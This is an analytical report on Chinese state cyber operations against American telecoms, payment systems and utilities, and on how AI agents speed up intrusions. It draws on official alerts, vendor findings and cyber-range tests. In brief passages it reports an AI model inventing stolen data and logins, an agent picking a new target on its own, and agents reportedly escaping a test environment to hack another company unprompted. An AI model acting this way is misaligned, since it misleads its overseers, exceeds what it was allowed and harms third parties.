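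The retained equipment matters mainly because it could give Chinese intelligence a way into the networks. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, though Beijing denies that it compels them to take part in illegal espionage. Removing the equipment would be expensive. Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security expert, supported much of the committee's programme but told Defense One that a wider campaign to replace foreign-made equipment was economically unrealistic and could disrupt the carriers' operations.

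### Why many diverted routes are mistakes

The committee found that networks associated with Chinese or Hong Kong carriers announced American internet addresses without permission 108,891 times between January 2018 and May 2025, a figure press accounts round to 109,000. It counted only announcements that lasted at least an hour and that a second source confirmed. They affected at least 477 American networks. Each one is a single observation of a route, so the total is not a count of victims or operations.

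The committee accepted that some of the events may have come from configuration errors or poor management, so its total is not a count of espionage attempts. *Methods and apparatus for finding global routing hijacks* (Sergeyev, Madory and Zmijewski, 2022), a patent for detecting malicious diversions, states that thousands of routing "hijacks" occur every day and that almost all are benign. The committee's total comes to about 40 a day, but it leaves out short events, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that unauthorised announcements are common everywhere.

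An engineer who mistypes a block of addresses can accidentally announce someone else's. A network can also cause a route leak by passing a route to neighbours who were never meant to receive it, often because of a configuration error (Bargisen, 2023, *BGP Incidents Brief History*). Some apparent hijacks may be legitimate. For example, a company that filters attack traffic may announce a customer's addresses under an arrangement that public records do not show. The committee tried to exclude such cases but could do so only where records suggested that the network had permission.

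Bargisen also warns that attackers may disguise a diversion as a leak, so an event that looks like an error may still be deliberate. The Internet Governance Project's *The folly of treating routing hijacks as a national security problem* (2018) criticised an earlier article for including malice in the definition of a hijack, and pointed out that such incidents are a daily problem for some operators.

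The committee reported a "massive surge" in diversions in September 2024, the month Salt Typhoon became public. It counted 1,305 that month, compared with a monthly average of about 1,220 over the whole period and nearer 800 since late 2018. China Mobile's network appeared in the routes to the hackers' servers, but the carrier's networks accounted for only 49 of the September diversions, close to their monthly average of 47.

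Some diversions do appear to have been deliberate. The Justice and Defense departments concluded that China Telecom had exploited weaknesses in BGP to misroute American traffic on at least six occasions. The committee's best argument is that someone on a network under Chinese control can copy any traffic that crosses it, even if the traffic arrived by accident.

### From watching traffic to stopping it

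Hackers can also use routers this way outside telephone companies. *China's 'Fire Ant' campaign used compromised Cisco routers* (Greig, 2026) describes an investigation by the Israeli security firm Sygnia, made public around the start of September. China-based hackers took over routers, copied traffic from several points in the victims' networks and collected administrators' passwords. They deleted files and hid logs to conceal their activity. They also used the victims' connections to reach other organisations, including critical infrastructure. Sygnia's researchers wrote that intruders who control routers gain "perspective" as well as reach. The company did not name the victims, so the public cannot tell whether any were carriers.

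All the conduct described in these cases is espionage or preparation for more of it. The public accounts do not report that Salt Typhoon or Fire Ant cut off anyone's service or tried to. Leatherman inferred the risk of disruption from the hackers' access, telling CyberScoop that access gained for spying can be turned to destructive use. That is a sound claim about capability, but the access is much weaker evidence of intent to disrupt than the evidence against Volt Typhoon, because telephone companies hold a great deal that a spy would want.

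Hackers who shut down a carrier's network would also lose their view of its traffic and give defenders a reason to search every router. Beijing might accept that loss at the start of a war, but it would have little reason to do so in peacetime. An outage could slow the investigation into its cause, since officials and engineers might depend on the same lines to talk to each other.

The public accounts of Salt Typhoon and Fire Ant describe no use of AI tools, and Salt Typhoon was probably inside American carriers by 2023, before AI agents could do much of this work. The House committee mentioned a cybersecurity language model that a China Unicom subsidiary built and Beijing included in a 2025 catalogue of new equipment, but the committee did not connect the model to any intrusion. Investigators might miss AI that hackers used away from the victim's network, for example to plan a break-in or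 sort what they had stolen. AI would speed up sorting the call records of a million people, but it is not publicly known whether Chinese intelligence has used it for that.

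## Attacks on payments, clearing and financial markets

A bank payment is a change to several sets of records. When a company sends $5 million to a supplier at another bank, the first bank lowers the company's balance and sends the second bank a payment message. The banks must then settle, which means moving money from one bank to the other. For large payments, this usually happens at the central bank, where both banks hold accounts. The central bank moves $5 million from the first bank's account to the second's, which makes the payment final. Cryptography helps banks check that payment messages are genuine, but AI models have recently found new weaknesses in it.

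Before banks settle their payments, a clearing house works out what each bank owes or is owed overall, so they do not have to settle every small payment separately. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $100 million, B owes Bank C $90 million, and C owes A $80 million. After clearing, A pays $20 million and B and C receive $10 million each, so the banks move $20 million instead of $270 million.

In financial markets, clearing houses also take on risk. They stand between the buyer and seller in a trade, so that the buyer is protected if the seller goes bankrupt, and they collect deposits from both to cover possible losses. In the market for US government bonds, called Treasuries, a settlement bank then exchanges the bonds for cash. The main settlement bank is BNY (Bank of New York Mellon). Many firms use the Treasuries they receive as security for overnight loans, so one late delivery can leave the next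 firm short of bonds or cash.

### Outages and false records

An attack on availability stops people from using a system. An attack on integrity leaves the system running but falsifies its records or gives people reason to doubt them.

Large payment systems sometimes fail without any attack. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's settlement system and a February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET services in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF staff note. They say such disruption can spill into core markets. But the failures were obvious to everyone, and banks could resume from balances they trusted once the systems were running again.

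False records are harder to recover from. If an intruder changed A's $100 million debt to $10 million in the example above, the clearing house would calculate that A should receive $70 million and B should pay $80 million. The totals would still balance. B would notice when it compared the result with its own books, but by then A might have lent the money to someone else. Staff would have to find the first false entry, and they could not safely restore a backup until they knew it was older than the intrusion.

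A bank that cannot tell which of its partners are solvent has good reason to stop lending to all of them, as do depositors to withdraw their money if they doubt their balances. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), warns that disruptions to payment and trading platforms "can be hard to detect and unwind".

The FBI's Brett Leatherman raised the same concern in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, reports that he listed high-frequency trading and financial networks alongside water plants and the power grid as systems whose loss of integrity would seriously affect communities and national security. High-frequency trading computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, so false prices could set off thousands of trades before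 a person looked at them. Leatherman did not report an attack of this kind.

Quietly corrupting financial records is difficult, however, because the two sides of a trade, their banks and the clearing house each keep a copy. A long outage can also damage confidence. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, says in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that even temporary disruptions, if repeated, could lead people to move their money abroad. A blackout could stop payments too, because finance relies heavily on electricity, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*.

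### Theft, ransom and espionage

In February 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 false payment instructions, totaling about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps some of its dollars. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. Bangladesh got back $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos. US prosecutors later charged a programmer who they said worked for the North Korean government.

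This was theft, apparently by a state that wanted money. It was also an attack on integrity, because the New York Fed's systems worked normally and settled false instructions. The theft did not cause a wider panic, probably because it affected one customer's account and gave other banks little reason to doubt their own balances.

In the second case, criminals made a system unavailable. On 8 November 2023, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. The brokerage cleared Treasury trades for other firms. The criminal gang LockBit claimed responsibility. The brokerage disconnected the affected systems, and BNY cut its electronic link to it. A messenger reportedly carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick.

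The brokerage temporarily owed BNY about $9 billion for trades it could not complete normally, and its Chinese parent had to put in more money. The brokerage said it had cleared the Treasury trades made on the day of the attack. Some traders blamed the hack for weak demand at an auction of 30-year Treasuries the next day, but the auction might have gone badly anyway. The wider market kept working. BNY's decision to disconnect made sense as self-protection, but if many firms did the same at once, one company's outage could spread across the market.

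The US Treasury breach of December 2024 affected the department itself, not the market in its bonds. Hackers got in through BeyondTrust, which supplied the department's remote support software, and reached several workstations and some unclassified documents. On 30 December the department told senators about the breach and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. Beijing denied the charge. Press reports said the hackers had entered the office that administers sanctions and the office of the Treasury secretary. Both would interest a foreign government trying to learn whom Washington would sanction next. The public evidence therefore indicates espionage, as it does for the QTFY group's break-in at the Federal Reserve.

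As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a state using AI to disrupt payments between the United States and China. The thefts and intrusions described here all took place before AI agents could carry out most of an intrusion themselves.

### Official warnings about frontier models

The Federal Reserve's 2025 cybersecurity report listed AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and risks from outside suppliers as emerging challenges, according to Adrian and colleagues. Officials became more alarmed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and stronger models have followed.

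On 1 May the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, held a roundtable on AI and cybersecurity. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said there that AI tools were evolving rapidly "much earlier than many expected", in a speech the Federal Reserve Board released as *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026).

The IMF note argues that the main danger is the scale of attacks, more than any new kind of attack. Banks rely on many of the same cloud services, operating systems and open-source programs, so a model that finds a flaw in one could expose hundreds of institutions at once. The ESRB adds that most cyber incidents in finance have so far stayed within one institution, and that stability depends on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping. Cheaper, more automated attacks would make overlap more likely.

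The ESRB also warns that rushed security fixes can cause outages. It says frontier models can cut the time between the first use of a flaw and its widespread exploitation from weeks to hours, so banks must install fixes faster and with less testing. Its example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which by some estimates cost the largest American companies more than $5 billion. AI could therefore contribute to a payment outage at a bank that no one had hacked. During a crisis over Taiwan, officials might at first mistake such an outage for an attack.

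On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey called on authorities to support the safe release of AI models and on financial firms to make sure they could recover from attacks (FSB, 2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported that the letter also urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". In September, the BIS paper *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) called frontier models a game changer for cyber threats but noted that they also help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents.

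*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a November study for the European Central Bank, argues that AI could give attackers an advantage over banks. AI would make attacks cheaper and faster while making protection more expensive, according to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). In the United States, contacts whom the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November stability report ranked cyberattacks among the risks with the worst potential consequences, according to the Chinese business news article *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

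These are mostly forecasts from organisations whose job includes warning about unlikely disasters. A survey of market contacts measures how worried they are, and the ESRB attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. The ESRB also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. The argument about shared software is the best supported, because the CrowdStrike outage showed how far one fault can spread without an attacker or an AI model.

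### Shared exposure as a restraint

Some scholars think financial ties discourage the two governments from attacking each other's banks, a kind of restraint the political scientist Joseph Nye called entanglement. Chinese exporters earn dollars, Chinese banks need access to dollar payments, and the Chinese state owns hundreds of billions of dollars in Treasuries. An attack that made people doubt the Treasury market's records would damage China's own savings. ICBC, a Chinese state bank, also helps clear Treasury trades, so a serious attack on American clearing could leave it with huge unpaid bills.

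The United States has similar reasons for caution, because American companies and investors own a great deal in China and the dollar's usefulness to Washington depends on trust. In 2003, American officials reportedly dropped a plan to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by hacking because they feared the damage would spread to banks in other countries. This is direct evidence that fear of spillover can stop an operation. The absence of any known attack by either country on the other's payment systems is weaker evidence, because fear of military retaliation would explain it equally well.

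The prospect of sanctions gives China less reason to refrain from a financial cyberattack. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network that carries most international payment messages. Chinese planners can expect something similar in a war over Taiwan. If Beijing thinks it is about to lose its dollars anyway, the fear of losing them will restrain it less. Sanctions also let Washington hurt Chinese banks openly without hacking them, and lift the penalty later. China cannot do the same to American banks because far less of the world's business is done in yuan, so a cyberattack may look more useful to Beijing than to Washington.

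China has also been reducing its exposure to the dollar system. Its holdings of US Treasuries fell from about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to less than $700 billion by late 2025, according to the US Treasury, and it has built its own system for cross-border payments in renminbi. But its stake in the dollar system is still very large, and it continues to trade with the United States. Chinese and American banks also use some of the same open-source software, so an attack that spread through a common flaw could reach banks in the attacker's own country.

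War also changes the incentives. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were at war, a hacking group widely linked to Israel said it had destroyed data at Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah. The attack suggests that a government at war may regard banks as legitimate targets. It is also consistent with the theory that financial exposure restrains governments, because Israel had almost no money at stake in Iranian banks. China would still have a reason to hesitate during a war, because a collapse of the Treasury market would hurt many countries it wanted to keep neutral.

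Attackers with little or no stake in the financial system are harder to restrain. North Korea has few legal dealings with American banks, and a ransomware gang would lose almost nothing if the Treasury market were disrupted. In the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, the most capable states spy on banks, while "second-tier" cyber powers carry out the coordinated disruption. The attacker in the disruption scenario strikes early because it can no longer hide its use of a frontier model and fears the model will leak. A financial stake would do little to restrain an attacker in that position.

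AI may add to the number of such attackers. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that running a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, and that with some cheaper models it could cost less than $100. These figures cover only the price of running the model. They do not show that a cheap model would succeed or that any model could take over a clearing house, but at these prices a lack of money would probably stop fewer people from trying.

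## What AI adds to an intrusion

AI changes how fast an intrusion moves, how many targets attackers can pursue at once, how much expertise they need and how much they spend. It has changed their methods much less. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued in early December, attackers with AI tools use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reported similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

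These tools combine AI agents with hacking software, much of which already existed. An operator sets a goal, and an agent tries an action, reads the result and picks its next step, while other agents do the same elsewhere.

### The 2025 campaign that used Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. The company announced the case on 13 November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and achieved "a handful of successful intrusions", according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently, from first examining a target to judging the value of the stolen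 data. At its peak Claude made several requests per second.

The estimate measures the share of the work, not of the decisions. People built the system around the model and supervised it. Someone who chooses the targets and decides when to go further may make most of the important decisions while doing a tenth of the work.

Some outside researchers doubted that the campaign had been very effective. Claude had reported data and logins it didn't have, so the hackers needed to check its results, and critics also thought the AI-generated malware was poor. Others said Anthropic had published too little detail to help defenders. Anthropic was also the only party that could see the whole operation, and because it sells Claude, it has some interest in how capable the model appears.

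These criticisms of that campaign were fair, but they are a poor guide to what came later. Anthropic attributed the attack to abilities that had barely existed a year earlier, such as following complex instructions and acting unsupervised for long stretches, and those abilities have kept improving. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reported that security experts had thought fully autonomous attacks were still 12 to 18 months away. A much clearer example came eight months later in Taiwan.

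### Agents inside energy companies

In early July 2026, hackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security firm Dream obtained the attackers' working files and reconstructed the campaign from them. Up to eight agents worked at once, in 12 waves over about four days. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. KEYT reported that the attack also reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, the government's IT suppliers and at least seven energy-sector companies.

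Dream's researchers called the attack "near-autonomous", CyberScoop reported, so "fully autonomous" slightly overstates it. The agents corrected their own mistakes and changed course when an approach failed. They also looked for previously unknown software flaws but found no confirmed way into any live system through them, according to TechRadar. The agents got in through familiar kinds of weakness.

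The hackers used open-source models, so no AI company could cut them off as Anthropic had done in 2025. Experts suspect an operator based in China, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this. Public accounts report thefts of data and passwords from the energy companies but no power outages. It is unclear from these accounts whether the agents got close to operational technology (OT). The thefts fit either spying or pre-positioning.

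### Speed and the number of targets

Two campaigns in autumn 2026 give a better idea of the pace. Both involved ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release in July.

Microsoft said on 21 October that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used the tool while exploiting a breach at the software supplier ConnectWise to reach its customers. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike described an October campaign in which a China-based group targeted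 more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

Nine out of 200 is a success rate of less than 5%. A team of human hackers with that rate would be wasting most of its time. An automated campaign loses much less when an attempt fails, so the attackers can target almost everyone and see who is vulnerable.

Working this fast can give attackers away. CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, and the FBI lists very quick decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI agent. Volt Typhoon, which spent years trying not to be noticed, might find such a tool too easy to detect. But an operator can tell agents to work slowly. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Axios that agents can already study a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts.

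### What the FBI means by "largely automated"

The FBI issued its first notice about ARTEX on 13 November 2026 and traced malicious use of the tool back to at least August. On 5 December it widened the warning to AI attack tools in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) calls ARTEX one example of a shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks" and says such campaigns had been hitting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October.

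The notices are poor evidence of how common these attacks are. The December notice gives no number of incidents and names no victims, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. The incidents the agencies handled themselves do establish that attackers are using these tools against American organisations.

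The code-hosting site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but the tool kept spreading. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belong to legitimate researchers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies.

A "largely automated" campaign can still have a person in charge. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the work, according to The Hacker News. But on 30 July, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a campaign in which the operator sent a single instruction and the agent later gave up on its first target and picked another, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that its own agents had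 got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone ordering it.

American agencies judged Volt Typhoon's purpose partly by its choice of victims, which assumes that people chose them deliberately. If an AI agent picks its own targets and breaks into a small water utility because the utility happened to be vulnerable, the target is weak evidence of what any government wanted. Officials who infer intent from the choice of target could wrongly conclude that a government planned to attack that utility.

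### Expertise

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other federal agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI to write scripts (short programs that automate a task) aimed at industrial controllers in the United States. The hackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software, according to the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce such working tools. They judged that the hackers were probably carrying out long-term reconnaissance and preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. Energy and water were among the sectors the hackers had targeted most.

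This is the strongest official evidence that AI has begun to matter on the OT side. However, the agencies described reconnaissance and testing, and said disruption could follow. They did not attribute the activity to any country. Siemens, which makes the controllers, said it had not seen more attacks than usual or any unknown flaws in its products, according to TechCentral.ie. Both accounts can be true, because attackers can build better tools for exploiting known flaws before they use those tools widely.

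Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, put the agencies' argument this way: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Obscurity used to give industrial systems some protection, because few hackers knew how they worked and most of those who did worked for leading states. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks AI is ending that protection, because attackers can now have an agent learn these systems for them. He expects less capable groups to gain abilities that only the top states used to have, CBINEWS reported.

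Anthropic's records of misuse support part of this. The company studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they get AI systems to carry out the parts of an attack together, which it calls orchestration, rather than in technical skill. Orchestration still takes expertise, but it is probably easier to learn. The sample is limited to people whom Anthropic caught.

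Restricting the most advanced models would not fully restore the old barrier. Researchers at the University of Toronto used an open-weight model from 2025 to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It found known flaws and moved through a test network without human direction. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, told people to worry less about frontier models than about the ones already on the market. His advice is sensible for poorly protected networks like those of many small utilities, but less so for well-defended ones, because stronger models have recently done far better against them.

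### Cost

Evidence on cost is thinner. After the Taiwan intrusions, Dream said that "the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed" while the cost of defending against one had not. Dream, which sells defence, inferred this from what the attackers achieved rather than from data on their spending.

A 2025 Stanford study compared AI agents with professional penetration testers in an authorised test on a real network. *Journal Club* (2025), a blog on AI security, noted the resulting headline that an $18-an-hour agent had outperformed human hackers. The professionals would have cost about $60 an hour. A price drop of two thirds would normally increase demand, but the saving is modest compared with the change in speed. The $18 figure also leaves out the cost of the people who set up the system and check its output.

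Lower costs should matter more to criminals and contractors than to governments. China's Ministry of State Security could already pay for hackers, and a lack of money probably did not keep China out of any particular American utility. Cheaper intrusions give a contractor like the one behind QTFY a reason to break in first and look for a buyer afterwards.

### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests are a better measure of what AI models can do than real campaigns, which show only what attackers have tried, and only when someone catches them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs frontier models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks.

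In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on OT, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10.

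Cooling Tower is the closest test in AISI's published results to an attack on an industrial plant. A success rate of three in 10 is poor for an attacker who needs a particular plant to fail on a particular night, but it would be good for one who has hundreds of possible targets and doesn't mind which of them fails. Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network, however, because nobody was defending them and the model started with access.

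AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limits. The trend lines are rough because few human experts have been timed on those long tasks.

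Newer models have gone further. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same week with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

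The result removes one objection to the earlier tests, that models succeeded only against weak networks with planted flaws. It is limited evidence about attacks on power stations because Zero Energy, despite its name, imitates the office IT of a company that produces sensitive commercial research (Digital Journal, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI also switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse. An ordinary customer would have to get past those safeguards, but a government that built or stole such a model would not.

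### Plans for attacks on industrial systems

In October 2026, Frenos, Proctor's company, published the largest public test of AI against industrial systems. Its researchers gave 10 models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. The models planned attacks but did not carry them out. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*).

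| Models in the Frenos test | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three strongest models | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The gaps between the models' scores are too wide to be luck. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, and chance alone would rarely move a score by more than six or seven percentage points. The ranking is odd, though, because an open-weight model beat three models that Frenos placed at the frontier. Perhaps those three refused more often, or the test suited some models better. Outsiders can't check either explanation because Frenos did not name any of the models.

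A successful plan in this test is also a long way from a successful attack. Real attackers would first have to obtain the information that Frenos supplied, and some of what they found might be wrong or years out of date. They would then have to carry out the plan in a plant whose staff might notice. Frenos sells security testing to industrial companies, so it benefits if they are worried. But its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software could have raised the scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) had reported a similar finding in September, that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use. Together the tests strongly suggest that the best models understand industrial systems.

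### From a break-in to physical damage

Nobody has publicly shown that AI can reliably cause lasting physical damage. As of early December 2026, no AI agent is publicly known to have caused a blackout or made water unsafe. In the summer of 2026 hackers attacked small American water systems and succeeded against badly protected equipment, but CBINEWS noted that there was no evidence they had used AI. This lack of evidence is only a weak sign that AI was not involved, because investigators might not recognise its effects. In February, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

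Damaging a plant requires knowledge of the physical process as well as of the computers. An intruder who can send a command to a pump may not know whether the command would harm anything, or whether staff would switch to manual control. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats the need for this knowledge as the main remaining barrier. The security company Kaspersky expects the barrier to weaken because engineers are putting their industrial problems to public AI models, and it thinks attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. This prediction is a guess, and it depends on what AI companies do with their customers' questions.

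Proctor thinks the barrier is already low. He described the activity in the August advisory as half of an attack and said "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". That may be true of a brief stoppage, but it is less plausible for damage that lasts for weeks. AI agents owe much of their success on IT networks to fast trial and error, and a failed login has almost no consequences for them. They would have far fewer chances at a plant, because a failed attempt may trip a safety system or bring an engineer to the control room. A state could practise on a replica, as Buchanan says states sometimes do, but replicas take time and money, and it is not clear that AI would save either.

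The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has suggested that future AI able to carry out an attack on critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a weapon comparable to nuclear arms. The comparison seems too strong unless many utilities failed at once and stayed down, since most places can get through a short outage.

Accidental disruption takes much less skill. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, and Sabin points out that even a failed attack could interrupt essential services. An agent exploring a utility's network at high speed might therefore stop a pump that the attacker only wanted to map. The more organisations that agents probe, the more likely such an accident becomes. The utility's staff would see a stopped pump and a foreign intruder, and would have no way of knowing that the stoppage was unintended.

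## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders of utilities

The models that help hackers find a way into a utility can also help engineers close it. Scholars have tended to think that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace but have never agreed on it, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). AI could shift the balance either way, and the effect may differ between a bank and a village waterworks. How fast a defender can act on what a model finds seems to matter at least as much as how good the model is.

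### Skill, search and late adopters

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argued in 2017 that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage is usually too broad a question to answer. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton compares what each side gains from an operation with what it spends, and says the comparison makes sense only for a particular operation between particular opponents. The main expense for both sides is skilled labour. Attackers often look stronger because they want something simple, such as copies of files, and because many organisations manage their computers badly.

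Attackers have less of an advantage in physical sabotage. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, whose nuclear programme it delayed by less than three months. The main expense was gathering intelligence on how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges, which is the kind of knowledge people pass on in person and rarely write down.

AI makes skilled labour cheaper for both sides, but a badly managed utility may not take advantage of it. If Slayton is right about what drives the costs of attack and defence, attackers should gain first, except when they want to cause precise physical damage. The need for unwritten knowledge may protect plants from such damage less than it did in 2017, because the best models now do well in tests of planning attacks on industrial systems.

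Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides put in more effort. Their model counts zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The expected number of zero-days is then:

A × (N − D) / N

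If a system has 10 flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days, meaning flaws it has found and the defender has not. The figure rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all 10. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who has missed fewer of them.

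In the model, cheap AI searches for software flaws have the same effect as attackers and defenders both searching harder. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software, so we cannot tell from the model whether defenders have reached the point beyond which more searching by both sides helps them. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers who use AI can add them quickly.

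Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders could benefit if both sides search for flaws with similar tools, because they may find the same ones, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that software maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's public records before the company reported them, which hints at such overlap.

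In this model, a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, but at a utility it stays useful until someone installs the fix. Murphy and Stone (2025) base their argument in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* on that delay. What they call "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. Such organisations have often escaped attack because there were too few skilled hackers to go after everyone. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection, because it makes each attack cheaper and shortens the time attackers need to turn a published flaw into a working attack.

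Late patching has caused large losses even without AI. In 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix, the WannaCry ransomware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage. The credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March of that year and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Hackers got in through that application in May, and the company took 76 days to notice. Equifax had a security department and regular audits, which most small utilities do not have.

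### A worked example of slow patching

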